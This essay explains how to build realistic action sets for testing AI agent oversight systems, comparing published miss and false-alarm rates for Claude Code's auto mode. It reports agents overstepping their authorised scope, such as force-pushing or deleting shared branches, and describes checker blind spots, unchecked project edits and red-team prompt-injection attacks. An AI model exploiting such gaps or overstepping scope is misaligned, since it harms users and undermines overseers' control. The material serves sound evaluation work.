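# Building realistic action distributions for testing agent oversight systems

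## What an action distribution is and why test results depend on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling software tools, such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a file editor or a mail service. Each tool call is one action, and its arguments give details such as the command to run, the file to change or the address to write to. An oversight system is any mechanism that reviews these actions and can allow, flag or stop them. To measure how often it stops harmless work and how often it lets harmful work through, its developers run it on a set of actions that people have already sorted into harmless and harmful.

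Test results depend on which actions are in the test set. An *action distribution* is the set of possible tool calls, in their contexts, with the frequency of each. Agents in an accounting office have a different distribution from agents in a software firm, and every test set has one too, even if nobody chose it. The definition includes context because the same call can be harmless in one session and harmful in another. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a git push, a command that uploads code, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The command is routine when it sends code to the team's private repository, but it leaks the code when the repository is public.

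Test results matter more now that software is taking over approvals from people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users before it ran commands or changed files, and they approved 97% of these requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A firm that replaces human approval with such a check needs to know the check's error rates on the firm's own work. Error rates measured elsewhere are useful only to the extent that the tested actions resemble those the firm's agents take.

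### One coding session

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a short session in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model runs the tests through the shell, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. This time they pass, and the model writes a closing message. The software around the model executes each tool call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

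That took five tool calls. Longer tasks take far more. An agent can make hundreds before it hands control back to the user, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A *session* is a run of tool calls and messages that share one context.

Several kinds of oversight can apply to such a session at different points. Guardrails are automatic checks at fixed points. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes input guardrails, which check the user's request before the main model starts, output guardrails, which check the final message, and tool guardrails, which check the arguments or results of the tool they are attached to.

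A *permission checker* approves or blocks a tool call before it runs, and is usually a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip this check, so only the two shell commands among the five calls in the auth.ts session would normally reach the checker. To judge them, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers remove the agent's prose so that it cannot persuade the checker to approve a call. They also remove tool outputs, because outsiders could plant instructions there.

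A monitor reads the record of a session, either during the session or afterwards. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that works afterwards. When security software raises an alert about something Codex did, an AI triage agent reads the logs, including the original request, the tool activity, the approvals and the results, and passes its analysis to the security staff. Human reviewers can therefore be involved either before a call runs, by approving or rejecting it while it is paused, or after the event, when they receive an alert with an account of what led up to it.

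A *control protocol* is a fixed procedure that combines monitoring, restrictions and human review, and is meant to work even if the agent acts against its operator. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of AI safety research priorities, treats that case separately from conventional monitoring.

These mechanisms face different actions even within one company. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can touch, and never went to the reviewing model. The reviewing model refused 7 of the other 720, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. Anyone who quotes a refusal rate therefore has to say which actions it covers.

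### From error rates to precision

A *dangerous action* is a tool call that the oversight system should stop under the stated policy. All other actions are acceptable. An action can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only local copies.

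Four quantities describe how an oversight system performs on a given set of actions. The *base rate*, b, is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of acceptable actions that the system blocks or flags. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. *Precision* is the share of blocked or flagged actions that are dangerous.

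The first three determine the fourth. Out of N actions, bN are dangerous, and the system catches a share 1 − m of them, which makes Nb(1 − m) true alarms. The remaining (1 − b)N actions are acceptable and produce N(1 − b)f false alarms. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given a dangerous action into the probability of a dangerous action given an alarm.

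Suppose a firm's coding agents send 300,000 tool calls a month to a permission checker, and 150 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.05%. The checker has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the figures Anthropic has published for its own checker. Now suppose the firm had first tested the checker on the same 150 dangerous calls and only 150 acceptable ones.

| | One month of real use | Half-dangerous test set |
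|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 150 | 150 |
| Acceptable calls | 299,850 | 150 |
| True alarms | about 125 | about 125 |
| False alarms | about 1,199 | fewer than 1 on average |
| Precision | about 9% | above 99% |

The checker and its error rates are the same in both columns, but nearly every alarm on the test set is genuine, while in real use only roughly one in eleven points to a dangerous action. Accuracy would be an even worse guide, because the checker decides 99.6% of the month's calls correctly, and a checker that approved everything would score 99.95%.

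The firm can also use the formula to see which improvements would raise precision most. If the checker caught every dangerous call, precision would rise only from 9% to 11%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 17%. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, a tenth of its current level.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches a computer system's records for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test for it. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving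 traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate were one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concludes that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms rather than their ability to recognise attacks.

How much of this applies to agents depends on who receives the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who would soon stop taking them seriously, and supported this with studies of control rooms in power stations and mills because nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. A permission checker can send its refusal back to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the job. Anthropic says a false alarm then leads to a single retry. In that case, the invented firm might accept a precision of 9%, but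 it probably would not if a person had to read all of the roughly 40 false alarms a day.

The base rate is easier to correct for than the mix of actions. A tester who knows the true base rate can use the formula to calculate the precision to expect in real use, whatever the proportions in the test set. But f and m are averages over many kinds of action, so they change with the mix. Suppose a checker wrongly blocks 0.1% of acceptable test runs and 3.1% of acceptable network requests. Its false-alarm rate is 0.4% if 90% of acceptable calls are test runs and the rest are network requests, but 1.6% if the two kinds are equally common. Correcting for the base rate does not account for this difference.

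Axelsson suspected a fault of this sort in the most ambitious evaluation of the time, which Lincoln Labs ran for the US defence research agency DARPA on simulated network traffic. When the testers introduced attacks that the detectors had not met before, detection rates fell sharply, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson guessed that the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent background traffic, so the detectors never faced activity that was unfamiliar but harmless. Axelsson could not check this because the data were not available. Whether or not the guess was right, a test set with excellent dangerous actions can still give a worthless false-alarm rate if its ordinary actions were prepared carelessly.

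### Where the methods come from

Two older fields have methods for testing a system under realistic use. In software reliability, John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs developed the *operational profile*, a list of the operations a system performs in use, with the probability of each. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to a 1987 book with two colleagues and says its purpose is to make tests, and the reliability measured in them, as realistic as possible. An example in Musa's 1999 slides begins with an answered voice call without a pager (probability 0.18), the same call unanswered (0.17) and a fax call (0.15), and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, define the statistical population to be tested as every possible scenario of use, including the exceptional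 ones, at its true frequency. They also warn that tests drawn from a profile exercise the common features most, so critical but seldom used features need special attention, which matters a good deal for agents. The other method, *workload characterization*, comes from computer performance analysis. Analysts record a machine in service, describe the record statistically (which requests arrive, how often, in what order, and how much work each one causes), and build a smaller artificial load with the same statistics to compare machines or settings.

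### Three uses of a test set

People test oversight systems for at least three reasons, and a set of actions that works well for one may be useless for the others.

One reason to test an oversight system is to estimate everyday friction, meaning how often the system gets in the way of acceptable work. A random sample of ordinary calls suits this purpose. In a random sample of 10,000 calls from the invented firm's traffic, the checker would raise about 40 false alarms, enough for a fair estimate. Trębacz and colleagues measured the usability of OpenAI's reviewing model this way, using a sample of the company's internal traffic.

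The same sample gives almost no information about residual risk, the harm that still gets past the system, because it would contain about five dangerous calls. A checker that misses 17% of dangerous calls has about a 39% chance of catching all five, so the firm could easily conclude that the checker is perfect. Testers therefore have to collect dangerous actions separately, from recorded incidents or by writing them. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios".

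Written cases may be easier or harder to spot than real dangerous actions. If the firm's checker missed 5% of the written cases, the firm would expect seven or eight misses a month but actually have about 25. To estimate residual risk, the firm needs a set of dangerous actions in the same proportions as agents attempt them. It also needs a separate estimate of the base rate, b. The expected number of misses is Nbm, where N is the number of actions and m is the miss rate, and b can't be estimated from a set that contains only dangerous actions.

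The remaining reason to test is to find weaknesses and fix them. How often an action occurs in real use hardly matters for this purpose, because a single reproducible failure is a useful finding. Red-teamers, the people or programs that search a system for failures, pick actions that the system is likely to get wrong. The share of failures in such a set therefore depends as much on how hard the red-teamers looked as on how good the system is. Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and used the successful ones to strengthen its checker. It published the miss rate on the synthetic attacks and warned readers not to treat it as the miss rate on real traffic.

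## One permission checker tested on different sets of actions

Between March and August 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode ranging from 5.7% to 81%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this setting, in which a permission checker, rather than the user, decides whether a tool call may run. Anthropic changed the checker during those months, but the rates differ mainly because each group of testers chose different actions and counted different things as dangerous.

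### How auto mode decides

A tool call can pass through three tiers. In the first, Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, text searches and code navigation, and calls that the user's own settings permit. Anthropic disables the broadest of these settings, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python script, because they would let the riskiest calls skip the checker. The second tier covers edits inside the project folder, which Anthropic exempts because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

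Everything else goes to the checker: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and launching further agents. The checker works in two stages. First, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the March tests) decides whether to block the call, without any reasoning and with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it decides not to block, the call runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

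The model's instructions contain more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on unknown code or services, and skipping review on shared systems. The model compares the call with these rules, then with a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares, and then with what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

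Because of the tiers, a dangerous action can get through by being wrongly approved or by never reaching the checker. A tester who counts only wrong approvals will report a lower miss rate than one who counts both.

### Anthropic's tests of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. To estimate false alarms, it used 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads or project edits, which skip the checker and so can't raise a false alarm. The more of these the sample contained, the higher the false alarm rate among the calls that were checked. If they made up half of the sample, that rate would be 0.8%. The sample also comes from a single AI company, whose staff may well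 run different commands from staff at a bank or a hospital.

The full checker missed about nine of 52 *overeager* actions, or 17%. In these actions, the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user had authorised. They came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, so the second stage, which removes most of the false alarms, also approves some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the model treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites shared history.

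Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It explains that the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it. This also means that an action that looked harmless to both the employee and later reviewers could not enter the set, and the checker may miss such actions more often than obvious ones. The true miss rate could therefore be above 17% even on Anthropic's own traffic.

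The checker missed only 5.7% of 1,000 data leaks that Anthropic generated. These included uploads of sensitive data, pushes of code to untrusted repositories and credentials placed inside web addresses, and many were disguised in some way. The checker caught these leaks more reliably than well-meant mistakes, but the two sets test different judgements. Hardly any user request could be mistaken for permission to send credentials to a stranger, whereas a request to "clean up" can be read in many ways.

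Anthropic also varied what the checker could read. When the checker could also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it performed worse on the overeager actions. When it could read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The checker's error rates on the same commands therefore depend on how much of the session it reads, and a test set that lists commands without the users' requests can't reproduce those rates.

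Anthropic considers the 17% figure a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully.

### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

Ten days later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher figure for auto mode. It used AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks in four families: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting code branches. The tasks in each family vary in how specific the request is (four levels), how much the task could affect (four levels) and whether it concerns a development or a production system (4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128). The user's aim is always clear and harmless, but the request leaves open exactly what the agent may act on.

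Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. For each task, Ji and colleagues listed which objects the agent was allowed to change and which it had to leave alone. A language model then labelled each action by checking it against that list. Human annotators independently labelled 50 of the actions and disagreed with the model on six. Reversing those six labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%.

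Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the checker. The published percentages fit only one set of whole numbers, so the counts can be reconstructed. The agent took 142 out-of-scope actions, and 51 of them were project edits that skipped the checker. The checker approved 64 of the other 91, a miss rate of 70.3%. Including the edits that skipped the checker, auto mode as a whole missed 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. The checker also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it judged, a false-alarm rate of 31.9%.

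The study's main criticism is based on the project edits. Ji and colleagues argue that Anthropic designed auto mode on the assumption that dangerous changes go through the shell, when many systems keep their live state in ordinary project files. Anthropic's answer is that developers can review edits through version control, but they find this less convincing when the edits happen during an automated session. The size of the gap is partly due to the test environment, which used simulated command-line tools. Agents often edited the state files directly when the tool they expected was unavailable. But the design has hardly changed. According to *Choose a permission mode* in Anthropic's current documentation, project edits still skip the checker, except for writes to protected paths such as the repository's own records and Claude Code's configuration.

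Results also varied within the benchmark. Auto mode missed 53.1% of out-of-scope actions in the job-cancelling tasks and 92.9% in the file-deletion tasks. Its false-alarm rate was 9.2% on development systems and 34.8% on production systems. The checker often stopped commands that deleted many things at once but rarely stopped a command aimed at one object that belonged to somebody else. Ji and colleagues infer that it responds to the size of an operation and doesn't verify whether the user is allowed to act on the target. Some of the false alarms came from retries. When the checker blocked a legitimate command to restart several services, the agent retried them one at a time, so a single disagreement could count several times.

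Ji and colleagues warn against applying their figures to everyday use, and attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". They are right that the workloads differ, but they treat Anthropic's 17% as a result on production traffic, and it comes from 52 hand-picked actions.

### Testers, flagged sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic published four more tests in August 2026. In one, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's requests in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught only six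 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so 110 got past both. As the testers' attention faded, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The people and the checker judged the same commands, so the comparison between them is sound in that respect, but the absolute figures are harder to use. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many overeager actions can look like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one or two that the checker always gets wrong could account for most of the 116 misses.

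Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted in a blog post that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Anthropic had addressed that option in March, writing that a sandbox is safe, but that somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic doesn't dispute that auto mode still misses some dangerous commands, and its August announcement recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

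Another of the August tests used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

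These percentages leave out the dangerous actions that the checker or the user stopped, so they are not miss rates. They also depend on which sessions the pipeline flags. Auto mode was still optional, so users chose their own group. People who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems, which would make auto mode look better than it is. Longer sessions, which Anthropic says auto mode makes possible, would make it look worse by giving the agent more chances to do harm.

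A rate per session also can't be compared directly with a rate per call. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a refusal. A false alarm rate of 0.4% per checked call would alone produce that share if each session had about 26 checked calls.

The synthetic attacks that Apollo Research placed in real coding records covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. After seeing some of the successful ones, Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though some of that gain comes from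 attacks Anthropic had already studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened version, so it is unknown how much legitimate work it blocks.

The last August test covered instructions that outsiders plant in web pages and other material an agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode off, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the checker had almost nothing to stop. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewing model switched on. A success rate of zero can therefore come from a cautious agent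 as well as from a good checker. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Trajectory Labs offers some, since it kept the scenarios from Anthropic, although Anthropic commissioned the work.

| Published | Actions | Size | Basis for calling an action dangerous | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 calls | Not stated | 0.4% false alarms |
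| March 2026 | Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 actions | An employee's refusal or a later flag | 17% missed |
| March 2026 | Generated data leaks | 1,000 actions | Dangerous by design | 5.7% missed |
| April 2026 | AmPermBench, all state-changing actions | 253 actions, 142 out of scope | List of permitted targets | 81.0% missed |
| April 2026 | AmPermBench, actions that reached the checker | 160 actions, 91 out of scope | List of permitted targets | 70.3% missed, 31.9% false alarms |
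| August 2026 | Commands swapped into paid testers' sessions | 1,053 commands | Dangerous by design | 11% missed (testers missed 86.4%) |
| August 2026 | Flagged production sessions | Not stated | A model's grades for harm and consent | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of sessions (6.3% with manual approval) |
| August 2026 | Apollo's attacks in real coding records | Not stated | Dangerous by design | 12% missed before strengthening, 7% after |
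| August 2026 | Planted instructions | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | Harmful outcome of the attack | No attack succeeded (0.09% without auto mode) |

### Where the differences come from

The drop from 12% to 7% in Apollo's test is due to the change in checker version, because the old and new versions faced the same attacks. No other pair of rows supports the same conclusion. The drop from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show that the checker improved, because the March actions came from agents trying to be helpful and the August actions from a vendor who wanted them to look dangerous.

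The effect of the actions is clearest within AmPermBench, where the checker version and labelling method stay fixed. A benchmark made only of its job-cancelling tasks would have given a miss rate of 53%, and one made only of its file-deletion tasks would have given 93%. The gap between 17% and 5.7% in Anthropic's March results also comes mostly from the actions, since the checker was the same and few people would dispute that sending credentials to a stranger is dangerous. Chance may also have contributed, because the 17% is based on only nine misses among 52 overeager actions.

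Labels matter most where consent is in doubt. An AmPermBench action is out of scope if it touches anything not on the list of permitted targets, even when nobody told the agent about the restriction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks on three products in November and found, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, that 132 of 143 out-of-scope labels depended on rules that appeared in neither the requests nor the tool outputs. These labels are defensible, because Anthropic's own rules treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. But a reviewer who asks whether a reasonable user would object might allow some of the actions that the list forbids.

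Besides consent, labellers have to settle which call in a session counts as dangerous. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when it runs or publishes the change. Two teams could therefore label different calls in the same session as dangerous. If a checker allowed the edit and blocked the later push, only the team that labelled the edit as dangerous would count a miss.

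Only part of the gap between 17% and 81% can be explained. The checker's version probably contributes little, since the two results date from within two weeks of each other and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in use for both. Leaving out the project edits lowers the AmPermBench figure to 70.3%, which accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points. The other 53 points come from harder actions and a stricter standard, both of which result from the same vague requests. To separate the two effects, reviewers would have to apply Anthropic's standard to the 91 actions that the checker judged in AmPermBench, and neither group did this.

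In the November run, the checker in a newer version of Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%, compared with 70% earlier. The agent was also newer and proposed its own actions, so the two checkers judged different sets, and the lower miss rate may not be due to a better checker.

The wording of the tasks also affects which actions a checker has to judge. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version stated what the agent was authorised to do. With the permission checker off, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated the limits, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it didn't (this figure is unrelated to the checker's 17% miss rate). A tester may therefore collect almost no dangerous actions with careful prompts but many with vague ones, mostly cases where it is disputable whether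 the agent exceeded its scope. Qu and colleagues also objected in May that vendors' tests of their own products cover one agent on a closed set of actions. The August tests partly address this objection, because outsiders wrote the attacks and withheld some of them from Anthropic, but other firms can still learn little from them about their own traffic.

The invented firm's estimates depend heavily on which test it uses. Its expected 25 or so misses and 1,200 false alarms a month are based on Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4%. With a miss rate of 5.7% it would expect only eight or nine misses, and with the 70.3% from AmPermBench about 105. A false-alarm rate of 31.9% would mean nearly 96,000 false alarms. To know which figures to expect, the firm would have to find out how many of its dangerous calls are leaks, how many are well-meant oversteps and how many follow from vague requests. None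 of the published tests weights its dangerous actions by how often agents attempt them. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions come closest because they arose in real work, though at Anthropic rather than at the firm.

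## Choosing the population, the unit and the list of operations

The invented firm needs its own operational profile to find out which error rates to expect. Before counting anything, it has to decide whose actions to include, whether to count calls or sessions, and which calls are similar enough to count as one operation.

### Musa's procedure, applied to agents

Musa worked out the standard procedure in the telephone industry. It starts with the organisations that buy a system and works down through their users, the modes in which the system runs and the functions it offers, to single operations. Each level has its own probabilities. The usual teaching example is Fone Follower, a service that forwards a subscriber's calls to wherever the subscriber is.

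| Musa's level | Telephone service | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Telephone companies | Organisation, such as a software firm or a bank |
| Users | Subscribers, system administrators | Kind of user, such as a developer or a data analyst |
| System modes | Busy hours, overnight maintenance | Permission mode: automatic checks, manual approval or no checks |
| Functions | Call forwarding | Task, such as fixing a failing test |
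| Operations | Processing a fax call | Tool call in context, such as running the tests after an edit |

Multiplying the probabilities at each level gives the share of calls that follow a given path. Suppose developers make 70% of the firm's tool calls, 90% of those calls happen in auto mode, 40% of those belong to bug fixes, and half of those are test runs. This path accounts for 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12.6% of all calls. Adding up every path that ends in a test run gives the overall probability of a test run. Because the levels are separate, a firm that later hires more analysts can update each user group's share of calls and keep the other probabilities.

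An operation's overall frequency can hide large differences between contexts. *Monitoring Informed Testing for IoT* (2018), which deals with software on millions of connected devices, recommends measuring how likely an operation is in a given context as well as overall. For example, deletions may be very rare among all of an agent's calls but common when someone has asked it to tidy up.

External systems and the system itself can start operations, as people do, according to Musa's slide *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999). In the firm, a scheduled job might start a session, and an agent might launch other agents. The firm would probably miss both if it made its list only by asking developers what they use agents for.

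Williams (2014) explains how to do the counting in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of slides based on Musa's course. Testers list the operations for each kind of initiator, ask an expert to review the list, count how often each operation occurs, and divide each count by the total. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations and takes about half a staff hour per operation. Williams reminds testers to include housekeeping operations, which reset or clean up data and are easy to forget. For agents, these include some of the riskiest work, as in the request to "clean up old branches".

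Musa defined an operation as a major task that the system completes before it returns control. The firm is testing the checker, so each tool call is one operation, because the checker completes its task when it receives the call and returns a decision. If the firm were testing the agent, fixing the tests in auth.ts would be one operation and its five tool calls would only be parts of it. With the checker as the system, the agent is the initiator, and unlike most telephone subscribers, it reacts to every refusal by trying something else. A stricter checker will therefore face more retries, and a profile recorded under one version of the checker may not quite fit the next.

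### Rare but critical operations

Musa's method distributes test cases in proportion to each operation's probability of use. Williams gives a simple reason. Suppose operation A makes up 90% of use and operation B 10%, each has ten faults, and the testers have time to fix ten in all. If they fix five in each, the number of remaining faults, weighted by use, is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If they fix nine in A and one in B, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

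The same rule almost eliminates tests of rare operations. Of 500 test cases for Fone Follower, 105 go to the most common kind of voice call, which has a probability of 0.21. Recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of 0.000001, so its share is 0.0005 of a test case, which rounds to zero. Musa's first remedy is to give every operation at least one test case.

The second remedy is for *critical operations*, those whose success adds great value and whose failure severely affects life, cost or the system's capability. Testers set a stricter failure target for such an operation, then divide the whole system's target by it to get the acceleration factor. Fone Follower as a whole may fail 100 times per million calls, but the target for hardware recovery is 0.025, so the factor is 100 / 0.025 = 4,000. Hardware recovery then gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

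Two tests can show whether recovery works at all, but they are far too few to confirm such a strict target. The factor is also only as good as the targets, which somebody has to choose. But because it is an explicit number, testers can later correct for the extra tests when they calculate an average for ordinary use.

### All actions or only the checked ones

In AmPermBench, auto mode's miss rate was higher for all state-changing actions than for those that reached the checker. The firm needs the wider population to estimate how much harm gets through and the narrower one to judge the checker. The two populations differ partly because the product exempts calls such as project edits from checking, and partly because of users' settings.

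Many Claude Code users let a wide range of commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for the shell by June 2026, which exempts matching commands from approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

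These settings make old approval records a poor guide to the calls an automatic checker will receive. A firm that used manual approval might take every request its developers had answered as its population. Commands covered by an allow-rule would be missing, because nobody had to approve them. But auto mode sets aside the very broad rules, so Python commands that never appeared in the old records would go to the checker. Calls from sessions that used to run without checks would also go to the checker if the firm moved those sessions to auto mode. The people who had switched the checks off may well have been doing longer or more unusual work than their colleagues.

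Narrow allow-rules still apply in auto mode, and they can make a checker look worse by removing safe calls from the set it judges. Suppose 135,000 of the firm's 300,000 monthly calls are test runs, and the checker wrongly blocks 3.1% of requests to outside services, which make up 10% of all calls, and 0.1% of everything else. It raises about 1,200 false alarms, a rate of 0.4%. If every developer then adds a rule that allows test runs, the checker judges only 165,000 calls and raises about 1,065 false alarms. Developers are interrupted less often, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.65%. If none of the 150 dangerous calls was a test run, the base rate of dangerous calls among those judged also rises, from 0.05% to 0.09%.

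The firm therefore has to write down an exact definition of its population. For the checker's error rates, a suitable definition is every tool call that reaches the checker in the auto mode sessions of the firm's own staff during one month, whether the checker approves or blocks it. A list of completed actions would leave out the blocked calls. The firm should separately count the calls that skip the checker, and record the reason for each, so that it can also calculate rates for auto mode as a whole.

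### Calls, steps and sessions

The firm can count single tool calls, steps (one reply from the model, with all the calls in it) or whole sessions. If 99 sessions contain 10 calls each and one more, an overnight data migration, contains 990, the migration accounts for half of the 1,980 calls. A random sample of 200 calls would then include about 100 from that one session.

If the checker wrongly blocks 1% of the calls in the short sessions and 5% in the migration, its false-alarm rate over all calls is 3%. If the firm instead averages the rates of the 100 sessions, it gets 1.04%. The firm should use the 3% to predict its total number of false alarms, and the 1.04% to tell a developer what to expect in a typical session. Anyone who reports only one of these figures should state which it is.

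The firm has also learned less than the number of calls suggests. The 990 calls in the migration come from one user and one task, and many of them probably touch the same few tables. If the checker misunderstands the task, it may repeat the same mistake dozens of times. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

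Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, show how large this effect can be. They asked three language models to read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical, and compared the best model with a majority vote of all three. Treating every run as independent, they estimated a failure probability of 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model and 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote, so the best model seemed better. When they counted each chemical once, the ranges widened to 0.4% to 34% and 5% to 41%, and the data no longer showed which was better. Nine chemicals are a very small sample, but a month of agent calls has the same weakness if most of the calls come from a few long sessions.

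Rates per session, such as the share of Gusto's sessions with a refusal, also depend on how long the sessions are. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4% per call and errors were independent, a session of 10 checked calls would have a 4% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 990 would have a 98% chance. Developers who gave their agents longer tasks would see refusals in more of their sessions, even if the checker had become slightly better. Zhao adds that anyone who counts tasks or conversations has to define where one ends, what resets between them, and how to count those that the user abandons. For example, a developer who returns to yesterday's conversation might be continuing a session or starting a new one.

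The unit may also affect how carefully people review. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run individual actions. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, so closer attention is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Still, an approval rate measured on individual actions is a poor guide to how often the same people would approve a plan.

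The tool call is the natural unit of judgement for the firm, since the checker decides on one call at a time. But the firm should sample sessions first and then calls within them, with a limit on the number of calls taken from any one session. It also has to keep the messages and calls that came before each sampled call.

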